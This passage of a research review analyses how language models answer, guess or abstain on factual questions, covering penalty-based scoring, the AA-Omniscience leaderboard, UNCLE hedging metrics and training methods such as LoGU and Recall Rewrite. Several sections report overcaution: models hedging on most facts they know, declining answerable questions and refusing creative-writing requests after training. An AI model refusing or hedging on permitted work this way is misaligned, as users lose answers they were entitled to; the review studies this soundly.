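| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
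| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini now came out ahead. The table also roughly shows how well it had chosen which questions to decline. Without the instruction to guess, 43% of its answers were right. With the instruction, it answered another 62% of the questions but gained only 5.8 points of accuracy, so about 9% of the extra answers were right, assuming its other answers stayed much the same. It was therefore much less likely to be right on the questions it had declined. Even so, more than half of the answers it gave without the instruction were wrong, so with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer it would have scored slightly below zero.

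Kalai and colleagues also tested whether the choice of scoring rule would discourage developers from adopting a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers a question twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. They tried this on four frontier models in February 2026. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from their published scores with and without a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right | Right, with the check | Wrong | Wrong, with the check |
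|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, by 3 to 13 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. (It can't catch an error that the model makes both times, a weakness it shares with the uncertainty-based detectors that Kim and colleagues tested.)

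When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. But abstaining is pointless when the penalty is zero, and for that case the researchers changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. A stated rule therefore lets a developer adapt the method to the penalty, but no single version of the method improved scores at every penalty.

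Stating the penalty also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

### Do models follow the stated rule?

A model that abstains more often under an open rubric may be following the rule, or it may only be reacting to the word "abstain". Moon (2026) tried to distinguish the two in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The main test put short factual questions from two public sets to 12 saved versions of four open models. The models had three to eight billion parameters, and the versions came from three stages of their training. The prompts followed Kalai and colleagues' wording.

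At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", abstentions rose to 91%. The threshold had almost no effect. With the extra line, raising it from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points.

Moon also looked for inconsistent decisions, such as declining a question at a threshold of 50% but answering it at 90%. A model that follows the rule can't do both if its confidence in the answer stays the same. Without the extra line, an average of 13.5% of the questions received such decisions, and for one version the share was 40%.

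The models might have failed because they didn't know their own chances of being right. To rule this out, Moon showed them an answer, told them the probability that it was correct, stated the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.037. Two of the four model families gave their own view of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, so for them the test doesn't cleanly isolate the ability to apply the rule. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated probability, so its result does suggest that it failed to apply the rule.

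*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that as the stated penalty for errors rose, models expressed about the same confidence and kept answering, even when an error lost far more points than a right answer gained. On two sets of very hard questions, their scores fell well below zero. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models with penalties as high as 100 points, at which answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Moon reviews earlier experiments with stated stakes and concludes that the stakes changed how often models abstained by less than the scoring rule required, or not at all. Models can also abstain too often. In one of those experiments, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a confidence threshold of only 10%.

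These results make it seem less likely that developers can control abstention just by stating a penalty, at least without further training. They don't weaken the case for scoring models this way, since models can fail a good test. Moon's models are also much smaller than the four Kalai and colleagues used, which abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one.

One alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model rate whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the rating into a realistic probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were right. But the conversion didn't transfer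 reliably between question sets. When Moon fitted it on each set and used it on the other, one of the two scores at a threshold of 75% was worse than the score for never answering.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is the best-known leaderboard that subtracts points for errors on factual questions. Its first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, removed ambiguous or easy ones, and used frontier models' answers to check that the set was difficult enough.

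Each question has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place (24.8 million Btu per ton). The models have no search engine, and the prompt tells them to admit when they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The prompt doesn't state a penalty for wrong answers, so the rubric is only partly open by the standard of Kalai and colleagues.

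Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then gives each answer one of four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coke question, "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not precise enough. A guess marked as a guess counts as not attempted, so a useful tentative guess gets no credit, as in UNCLE. In one of the grader's worked examples, a model writes that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, but the grade is still "not attempted".

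The rules for numbers are less consistent. The grader is instructed to accept "100.2 million" when the reference is 100 million, but to mark "28.1 million" only partially correct when the reference is 28 million.

Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. (Here *p* is a count, not a probability.) Jackson and colleagues compute three figures:

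| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*) |
| Net score | 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*) |
| Hallucination rate | *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*) |

The net score, called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. It subtracts one point for each error, so it favors answering only when confidence is above 50%. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues mention possibly halving the penalty, which would lower the confidence threshold to one third.

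When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Those rates apply to the 61% of questions each model did not get right, so Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives net scores of about 0 and −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, because it was wrong on only about 31% of questions, though its accuracy was lower at 36%.

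A model with low accuracy can also have a low hallucination rate if it rarely answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was only 26% at launch, but its accuracy was 16%, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones. In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 1%.

### When every miss counts as unknown

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate resembles the complement of UUR, UNCLE's share of unknown facts that the model hedged. Both measure what a model does when it lacks the answer. UNCLE uses a separate probe to find those cases, while AA-Omniscience treats every question the model didn't get right as one it couldn't answer. The hallucination rate therefore needs only a single pass, which makes it practical to compute for every new model.

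In terms of UNCLE's six cells, and leaving out partial answers, the two measures are:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | (*b* + *e*) / (*b* + *c* + *e* + *f*) |
| 1 − UUR | (*d* + *e*) / (*d* + *e* + *f*) |

They are equal when *b*, *c* and *d* are all zero, that is, when the model states every known fact correctly and never gets an unknown one right.

AA-Omniscience counts the right answers in cell *d* as knowledge, so a lucky guess raises accuracy and is left out of the hallucination rate. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 100 questions and guesses on half of them. If 10% of its guesses are right, its hallucination rate on those questions is 45 out of 95, or 47%, close to the 50% it guessed on. On yes-or-no questions, where half the guesses would be right, the rate would be 25 out of 75, or 33%. This distortion is small in AA-Omniscience because most of its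 questions ask for a precise name, date or number.

Cell *c*, where the model hedges on facts it knows, causes a bigger problem, because these hedges lower the hallucination rate just as justified ones do. Among the three hypothetical models with an accuracy of 60%, the rate is 100% for the guesser and 0% for both the matcher and the over-hedger. The matcher and the over-hedger also have the same net score, 60, so all three of their AA-Omniscience figures are identical, even though the over-hedger knew three more answers.

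Llama-3-8B's reconstructed results on UNCLE's paragraphs show the same problem in a real model. Out of 1,000 aspects, it got 416 wrong and hedged on 10, which gives a hallucination rate of 97.7%. The remaining 2.3% is about twice its UUR of 1.1%, which seems to be mainly because 6 of the 10 hedges were on facts it knew.

A second pass without a probe could reveal some of this. When Kalai and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to guess on SimpleQA, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. It had left about a third of the questions unanswered, so the nine-point gain suggests it could have answered roughly a quarter of those correctly. Some of those answers would have been lucky guesses, and finding out how many would still require a repeated probe.

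### The leading models in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the original set. At the start of November, different models led the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) leaderboard on accuracy and net score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 came second on net score with 48.

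The published figures are enough to work out how often the two leaders were wrong. Fable 5.1's net score is its accuracy minus its share of wrong answers, so it was wrong on 68 − 46 = 22% of all questions. For Gemini 4 Carbon, let *A* be its accuracy. Its share of wrong answers is 0.11 × (1 − *A*), so

*A* − 0.11 × (1 − *A*) = 0.54

which gives an accuracy of about 59%, with about 5% of the answers wrong.

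| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

(The second row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers and about 17 more wrong ones. An accuracy score would show only the increase in right answers.

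Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. On these figures, Fable 5.1 scores higher only if the deduction for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. If the deduction is three times the credit, so that answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. This is a little unfair to both, since neither model was told of such a penalty and either might have answered differently if it had been.

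Gemini 4 Carbon left more than a third of the questions without a full answer, and the leaderboard doesn't show how many of those it could have answered. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had an even lower hallucination rate of 4%, but its net score was no higher than Fable 5.1's, so its accuracy can't have been above about 49%.

The ranking's scores for Claude models also include "fallback", where a different Claude model answers when a safety filter flags a question. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Claude Fable 5 and recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its wider set of benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions such as those in AA-Omniscience. The ranking also predates Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released later in November.

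### Developers' own figures

AI companies now publish some of these figures themselves, in the system cards that describe a new model's tests and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reported abstentions, right answers and errors separately for SimpleQA. In the version that Kalai and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5-mini (listed as gpt-5-thinking-mini) abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The shares for o4-mini were 1%, 24% and 75%. Both models abstained more often in the later run described above, so shares on the same test can differ noticeably between runs.

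Anthropic used a net score, right answers minus wrong ones, in its early 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports this score for the public questions from AA-Omniscience and also charts the shares of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. Anthropic ran this test on Mythos, which is the same model as Fable with different safeguards.

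Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1, slightly below Mythos 5, though the difference was within the margin of error. The net score doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. A score of 0.57 could mean anything from 57% right and none wrong to 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found the same pattern in the Fable versions, using the original questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. These figures imply that wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Right and wrong answers each gained 1.8 points, so the net score stayed at about 43. The newer model therefore looks better on accuracy and unchanged on net score, but it did worse for a user who wants answers only above 75% confidence, because each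 error would then cancel three right answers.

The two sources agree on the direction of the change but not on the level. Anthropic's 0.57 corresponds to 57 on Artificial Analysis' scale, 14 points above the roughly 43 that Artificial Analysis measured for the same underlying model. The choice of questions probably doesn't explain the gap, because Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between public and private questions when it compared them for 86 models on version 1.1. Anthropic used three grades where Artificial Analysis uses four, but partial answers made up only about 2% of Fable 5.1's results. Fallback to other models may explain some of the gap, and the prompt, the grader or the amount of reasoning allowed could explain the rest. Until developers use the same setup, readers can compare versions of a model within one system card, but can't reliably compare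 published shares across companies.

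## Over-hedging after prompting and training

The models in UNCLE hardly ever hedged when the prompt only told them to express uncertainty, so Yang and colleagues tried stronger methods. They first added ten handwritten example answers to the prompt, each containing an expression of doubt. On short questions, the examples raised the share of unknown facts that Llama-3-8B hedged (UUR) from 2.4% to 86.2%, and its accuracy on unhedged answers (FA) from 63.3% to 72.4%. But the share of known facts it stated correctly (KCR) fell from 89.2% to 23.4%.

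The other rates show what happened to those known facts. For every 1,000 aspects:

1. EA was 47.6%, which puts the known share at (47.6 − 86.2) / (23.4 − 86.2), or 61.5%. The model knew 615 aspects and didn't know 385.
2. It hedged 86.2% of the 385 unknown aspects, which is 332.
3. UA was 41.3%, so these 332 made up 41.3% of all its hedges. It hedged 804 aspects in total, including 472 known ones.
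4. The model therefore hedged on 472 of the 615 facts it knew, or about 77%.

KCR supports the same conclusion. The model failed to state 76.6% of the known facts correctly, and nearly all of these failures must have been hedges rather than wrong answers.

| Short answers, per 1,000 aspects | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stated plainly | 619 | 142 |
| Wrong, stated plainly | 359 | 54 |
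| Hedged, known | 13 | 472 |
| Hedged, unknown | 9 | 332 |

The examples removed 85% of the model's confident errors but also 77% of its right answers. FA rose because it excludes hedged aspects. EA, which counts hedges on known facts as failures, fell from 55.8% to 47.6%.

The examples probably caused much of this. An example paragraph can state some facts plainly and hedge on others, but a short answer that expresses doubt usually contains nothing else. If all ten short examples only expressed doubt, the model may have learned to answer every question with "I'm not sure". With ten paragraph examples, Llama-3-8B hedged on only 12.5% of unknown facts, and its KCR fell much less, from 81.6% to 75.8%.

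Yang and colleagues also tried pairing each good answer they showed the model with a bad one that expressed no doubt. On short questions this made the over-hedging worse, with a UUR of 92.1% and a KCR of 13.9%. A third method had the model write a draft and then revise its uncertain claims. The published rates for Llama-3-8B's short answers under this method are impossible, since they imply that the model hedged on more known facts than there were.

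Examples don't always lead to such extreme caution. With ten examples, Mistral-7B hedged on 58.1% of the unknown facts in short questions and still stated 67.5% of the known ones correctly. Its EA rose from 53.8% to 63.6%.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A higher UUR can mean that a model has got better at recognizing what it doesn't know, or only that it hedges more. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, distinguishes these two cases. It describes an observer by its sensitivity, or how well it can tell two states apart, and its criterion, or how much evidence it needs before it responds. Paying people more for each signal they detect changes their criterion, and making the signal fainter lowers their sensitivity. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the theory to language models.

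In UNCLE, the two states are "unknown" and "known", and the response is a hedge. Suppose every fact gives rise to some amount of internal doubt, and the model hedges when the doubt exceeds a threshold. Doubt varies from fact to fact along a normal curve, and the curve for unknown facts has a higher average. The hit rate *H* is the share of unknown facts that the model hedges, which is UUR. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of known facts that it hedges. Sensitivity, written *d*′, and the criterion *c* are then

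*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the average, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A *d*′ of 0 means the hedges carry no information about what the model knows, and a *d*′ of 1 means the two curves are one standard deviation apart. The model is reluctant to hedge if *c* is positive and hedges readily if *c* is negative.

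For Llama-3-8B's short answers without examples, *H* is 2.4% and *F* is 2.1%, which gives a *d*′ of 0.07 and a criterion of 2.0. With ten examples, *H* is 86.2% and *F* is 77%, so *d*′ is 0.36 and the criterion is −0.9. Sensitivity improved a little, but most of the change was in the criterion. If only the criterion had changed, the model would have hedged on about 85% of the known facts at a UUR of 86.2%, not much more than the 77% observed.

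The result for paragraphs is better. Without examples, *d*′ is 0.04, which isn't distinguishable from zero with so few hedges. With ten examples, the model hedged on 12.5% of unknown facts but only 4.4% of known ones, which gives a *d*′ of 0.56. Ten examples can't have taught the model much about the limits of its own knowledge, so it probably already had some relevant information that it wasn't using.

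These figures have two weaknesses. First, the formula for *d*′ assumes that the two curves are equally wide, which we can't check from a single pair of rates. If they aren't, moving the threshold alone would change *d*′ somewhat. Second, *d*′ can rise without self-knowledge. Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn simple rules, such as always hedging on rare names. In UNCLE, a rule like "hedge on exact dates, but not on a film's language" would raise *d*′ because models know some kinds of fact much more often than others.

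### Confidence that doesn't reach the wording

A model's token probabilities can indicate how much information it has about its own errors. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested this on four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. The models answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, giving 224,000 answers. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer, so the study ignored hedges.

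Human researchers usually divide a person's sensitivity to their own errors by their sensitivity in the task itself. The result, called metacognitive efficiency, corrects for the fact that some people are simply better at the task. This ratio requires a task with two possible responses, and an open question has many. Cacioli instead measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once the confidence is known:

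efficiency = *I*(correctness; confidence) / *H*(correctness)

Here *I* is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and *H* is entropy, or the initial uncertainty (not the hit rate above). The score is 0 if confidence provides no information about errors and 1 if it can be used to identify every error.

| Model | Accuracy | Efficiency | Accuracy on its most confident half |
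|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | not given |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 80.1% |

On trivia questions at temperature 1, the highest of these scores is about twice the lowest. Gemma was the most accurate model overall, but it gained the least from answering only when confident, and the instruct version of Llama overtook it.

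The first two versions of the study reported that efficiency fell steadily as accuracy rose. The July 2026 version withdraws this result because the grading program had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mostly where a model put the answer inside a longer sentence. After the correction, the rank correlation between efficiency and accuracy was −0.80 on trivia questions and zero on a second set. The study covered only four models, so neither figure is strong evidence about language models in general. Some grading errors remain, so the order of the models could still change.

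Cacioli found that the token probabilities of Llama-3-8B's instruct version separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83. In UNCLE, the same model's hedges separated known facts from unknown ones with an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance. The questions and labels differ, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model had a usable signal that its wording didn't convey. Training is one way to make the wording reflect that signal.

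### Teaching a model to hedge

In UNCLE, Yang and colleagues compare two kinds of training data. For short answers, they use the Idk method of Cheng and colleagues, which counts a question as known only if all ten of the model's sampled answers are correct. The model learns to prefer the right answer over a refusal on known questions, and a refusal over a wrong answer on the rest.

For long answers they use the method from LoGU, which works on single claims:

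1. The model writes an answer to an open request, such as one for a biography.
2. GPT-4o splits the answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia or search results.
3. To make a good version, GPT-4o keeps the true claims and rewrites false ones as specific hedges. "She was born on August 15, 1974" might become "I am not sure when she was born."
4. To make a bad version, it does the reverse, keeping the false claims and hedging on true ones.
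5. GPT-4o joins the claims in each version into a fluent text.

Yang and colleagues limit hedges to a set share α of the claims in each text. The good version therefore contains at most α/(1 − α) hedges for every true claim. With eight true claims, a 20% limit allows two hedges. The good version leaves out any remaining false claims, so the model also learns to write less about what it doesn't know.

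Both methods then train the model in two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, teaches it to imitate the good versions. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), shows it pairs of texts and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. LoGU ranks the good version above the original answer and the original above the bad version, which gives three pairs per request. For each pair, the training minimizes

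−log σ(β [*r*(better) − *r*(worse)])

where *r* is the logarithm of how many times more probable the text has become since the first stage, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move. The first stage is meant to get the model to hedge at all, and the second to make it hedge in the right places.

In 2024, this looked very successful. On biographies, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on unhedged claims rose from 51.9% to 58.5% after the first stage and 71.4% after the second. Accuracy also rose from 85.5% to 91.5% on LongFact, a set of requests covering 38 topics, and from 74.4% to 86.0% on WildHallu, which asks about things real users had mentioned to chatbots. Readers found the answers most helpful when the limit on hedges was 20%. At 60%, they rated the answers less helpful and less fluent.

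The trade-off depended heavily on how often the model was already right. In Mistral-7B's answers, the training removed 4.8 wrong claims per answer on WildHallu and lost 1.9 right ones. On LongFact, where 86% of the claims were already right, it removed 2.5 wrong claims and lost 6.6 right ones. A model that is usually right makes few false claims, so more of the claims it hedges or drops are likely to be true.

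LoGU also offers some evidence that a model should be trained on data built from its own answers. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on data built from Mistral's answers, and its accuracy after both stages was between 1.6 and 3.3 points lower than with its own data. They conclude that one model's gaps in knowledge don't match another's, and that this matters mainly in the second stage. The second conclusion is doubtful because the largest drop, from 58.5% to 46.8% on biographies, came after the first stage alone.

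Even a model's own data can go out of date because, as Yona and colleagues point out, the labels stay fixed while training changes the model. If the model can now answer a question labeled "I don't know", the example teaches it to express unwarranted doubt.

### Trained models on UNCLE

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on the short data (Short-DPO), the long data (Long-DPO), or a mixture with 70% long data (Mix-DPO). Each version used 40,000 examples in the first stage and 20,000 in the second, none of them from UNCLE. The researchers wanted to change what the models express without changing what they know, so they updated only the attention layers. Earlier research suggests that other layers store most facts.

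The tables show results for Llama-3-8B. The share of known facts hedged, *d*′ and the criterion aren't among the published rates and are calculated here using a known share of 61.5%. The first five columns of figures are percentages.

Paragraphs:

| Method | FA | UUR | Known facts hedged | KCR | EA | *d*′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 58.0 | 1.1 | 1 | 81.6 | 50.7 | 0.04 | 2.3 |
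| Ten examples | 58.1 | 12.5 | 4 | 75.8 | 51.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Short-DPO | 56.7 | 13.4 | 9 | 73.7 | 50.5 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| Mix-DPO | 58.5 | 34.2 | 17 | 65.7 | 53.6 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Long-DPO | 51.5 | 40.7 | 17 | 57.6 | 51.1 | 0.71 | 0.6 |

Short answers:

| Method | FA | UUR | Known facts hedged | KCR | EA | *d*′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 63.3 | 2.4 | 2 | 89.2 | 55.8 | 0.07 | 2.0 |
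| Ten examples | 72.4 | 86.2 | 77 | 23.4 | 47.6 | 0.36 | −0.9 |
| Short-DPO | 69.2 | 38.6 | 14 | 79.5 | 63.7 | 0.77 | 0.7 |
| Mix-DPO | 69.3 | 38.1 | 15 | 79.4 | 63.5 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Long-DPO | 79.3 | 71.3 | 37 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 0.91 | −0.1 |

Long-DPO had the highest *d*′ in both formats, so it did more than make the model more cautious. But on paragraphs, UUR rose by about 40 points on the 38% of facts the model didn't know, while KCR fell by 24 points on the 62% it knew. The gain and the loss almost cancelled out, so EA hardly changed.

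Training was a poor trade for readers of the paragraphs. Out of every 1,000 aspects, the trained model hedged 263. Training reduced wrong answers by 58, from 416 to 358, but it also reduced right answers by 194, from 574 to 380.

Over-hedging explains only about two thirds of the fall in KCR. The share of known facts that the model hedged rose by 16 points, and the share that it got wrong or left out rose by 8 points. Omissions are a likely cause of the second rise, because UNCLE counts them as errors and the LoGU data teaches models to leave out some of what they don't know. This would also help explain why the same method raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy by almost 20 points on open requests for biographies but lowered it by 6.5 points on UNCLE's paragraphs. In the biographies, the model chooses its own content, so leaving out a weak claim doesn't count as an error. Damage to the model's recall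 is another possible cause of the second rise.

Some of the over-hedging with the short data also comes from the mismatch between that data's all-of-ten rule and UNCLE's any-of-five rule. A model that learned the first rule perfectly would still hedge on many facts that UNCLE counts as known.

The results for Mistral-7B were somewhat better. Long-DPO raised its UUR on paragraphs from 2.2% to 37.8%, lowered its KCR from 78.9% to 62.2%, and raised its EA from 46.9% to 52.0%. On short questions, however, putting ten examples in the prompt worked better than Long-DPO. Both methods gave a UUR of 58.1%, but the KCR was 67.5% with the examples and 62.7% with Long-DPO.

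### From long answers to short ones

Training on long answers carried over to short questions for both models, while training on short answers did little for paragraphs. After Short-DPO, Llama-3-8B hedged on 38.6% of the unknown facts in short questions but only 13.4% of those in paragraphs. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model which has learned to handle several aspects at once can handle a single one more easily. The form of the refusals may also matter, because the short data teaches the model to replace its whole answer with a refusal, not to hedge on one detail in a paragraph. The subject matter also complicates the comparison. The long data includes biographies and other descriptions of named things, much like UNCLE, while the short data consists of trivia.

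As Yang and colleagues raised the share of long data in the mixture from 10% to 90%, Mistral-7B's EA on short questions fell by almost 8%, while its EA on paragraphs rose at first and then declined. They chose a 70% share after seeing these results, which may make Mix-DPO look slightly better than it would on new questions.

The trained models also hedged on some facts in one format but not the other. After Long-DPO, Llama-3-8B hedged on 50% of all aspects in short answers and 26% in paragraphs, so at least 24% were hedged only in short answers. With ten examples in the prompt, that minimum was 73%. Yang and colleagues measured the overlap directly and also found many facts that a model hedged in only one format, but their percentages are inconsistent with their other results. They report that after Short-DPO, Llama-3-8B hedged on 40.1% of aspects in both formats, but its rates imply that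 it hedged on only about 11% of aspects in paragraphs.

### What weak discrimination costs

A better threshold can't make up for low sensitivity. Yona and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. The confidence scores for right and wrong answers are drawn from two overlapping distributions. The AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, is 0.71. They then calibrate the scores almost perfectly and withhold every answer that scores below a threshold.

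To cut wrong answers from 25% of all questions to 5%, the simulated model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, it would then give 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about one in eight of its answers would be wrong. With the same two distributions, it would have to withhold about 97% of its right answers to reduce that share to 5%.

Yona and colleagues also estimate how much is lost at higher AUROCs. For comparison, the last column gives the amount lost under the equal-variance normal curves of signal detection theory, where each AUROC corresponds to one value of *d*′.

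| AUROC | Equivalent *d*′ | Right answers withheld in the simulation | Under normal curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.78 | 52% | 52% |
| 0.85 | 1.47 | about 28% | 27% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | under 5% | 7% |

The two calculations agree well, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact shape of the distributions. Yona and colleagues report that published methods usually reach an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Llama-3-8B's *d*′ of 0.71 on paragraphs after Long-DPO corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69, just below that range. The comparison is imperfect because UNCLE tests whether a model separates unknown facts from known ones, rather than wrong answers from right ones.

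Yona and colleagues want researchers to compare methods at the same error rate, because a method can reduce errors just by making a model decline more questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) shows this in models that answer from retrieved documents. After training, one three-billion-parameter model declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Before training, it could answer 43.2% of the answerable questions it now declined. On the questions it still attempted, it was about as accurate as before.

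### Training on what the model already knows

*Purging the Gray Zone*, a 2026 paper on this kind of training, likewise lists declining to answer too often and guessing too often as its two common failures. One alternative is to stop teaching models to state facts that they don't know. Becker and colleagues do this with a method they call Recall Rewrite. They took 3,468 replies written by volunteers and used their probe of repeated, reworded questions to find which claims the base model Qwen3-4B knew. GPT-5-mini then removed the other claims, or wrote a refusal if too little remained to answer the request. Finally, they trained Qwen3-4B on the edited replies.

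On requests for 500 biographies, 36.0% of the model's claims were supported after training on the original replies, compared with 56.2% after Recall Rewrite. Supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, while unsupported claims fell by more than three quarters, from about 9,000 to about 2,000. The model also declined 252 requests, up from 4. Becker and colleagues found that it declined almost only where the ordinary model had invented things, so on biographies it chose fairly well what to decline. The test's headline score rose more, from 34.1% to 76.4%, but it counts every refusal as fully accurate.

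A controlled test supports their explanation. Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same requests and the same 302 refusals, and varied the share of known claims in the other replies.

| Known claims in training | Biographies declined (of 500) | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |

Refusals in the training data had almost no effect as long as other replies in the data stated facts that the model didn't know. Removing half of these unknown claims barely helped. The replies also differed in length, from an average of 12.6 claims in the first set to 16.5 in the last, which may have affected the comparison.

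The results on refusals are less impressive than they first appear. Becker and colleagues used UnknownBench, which mixes equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in three tests. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of refusals that were justified) with recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined). Because the two groups are equal in size, precision and recall are enough to calculate how many answerable questions the model declined, and therefore *d*′.

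| Unanswerable questions | Training | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | F1 | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | Original replies | 56.6% | 12% | 67.4% | 1.37 |
| | Recall Rewrite | 64.1% | 23% | 68.7% | 1.12 |
| Invented concepts | Original replies | 43.9% | 12% | 56.4% | 1.04 |
| | Recall Rewrite | 66.3% | 27% | 68.8% | 1.05 |
| A noun replaced by an invented one | Original replies | 50.7% | 24% | 58.0% | 0.72 |
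| | Recall Rewrite | 79.1% | 47% | 69.9% | 0.88 |

F1 rose in all three tests, but *d*′ rose in only one, stayed the same in another and fell in the third. On these questions, Recall Rewrite mostly made the model decline more. A model that declined every question would have an F1 of 66.7%, only two or three points below Recall Rewrite's scores. The model also became cautious on tasks where caution made no sense. In an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 requests, most of them for creative writing.

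Other researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the reward for each. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of the reward for "I don't know" controls the trade-off between higher accuracy and fewer wrong answers. Giving the same reward for declining any question can change how confident a model must be before it answers, but it gives no extra credit for declining the questions the model is least able to answer.

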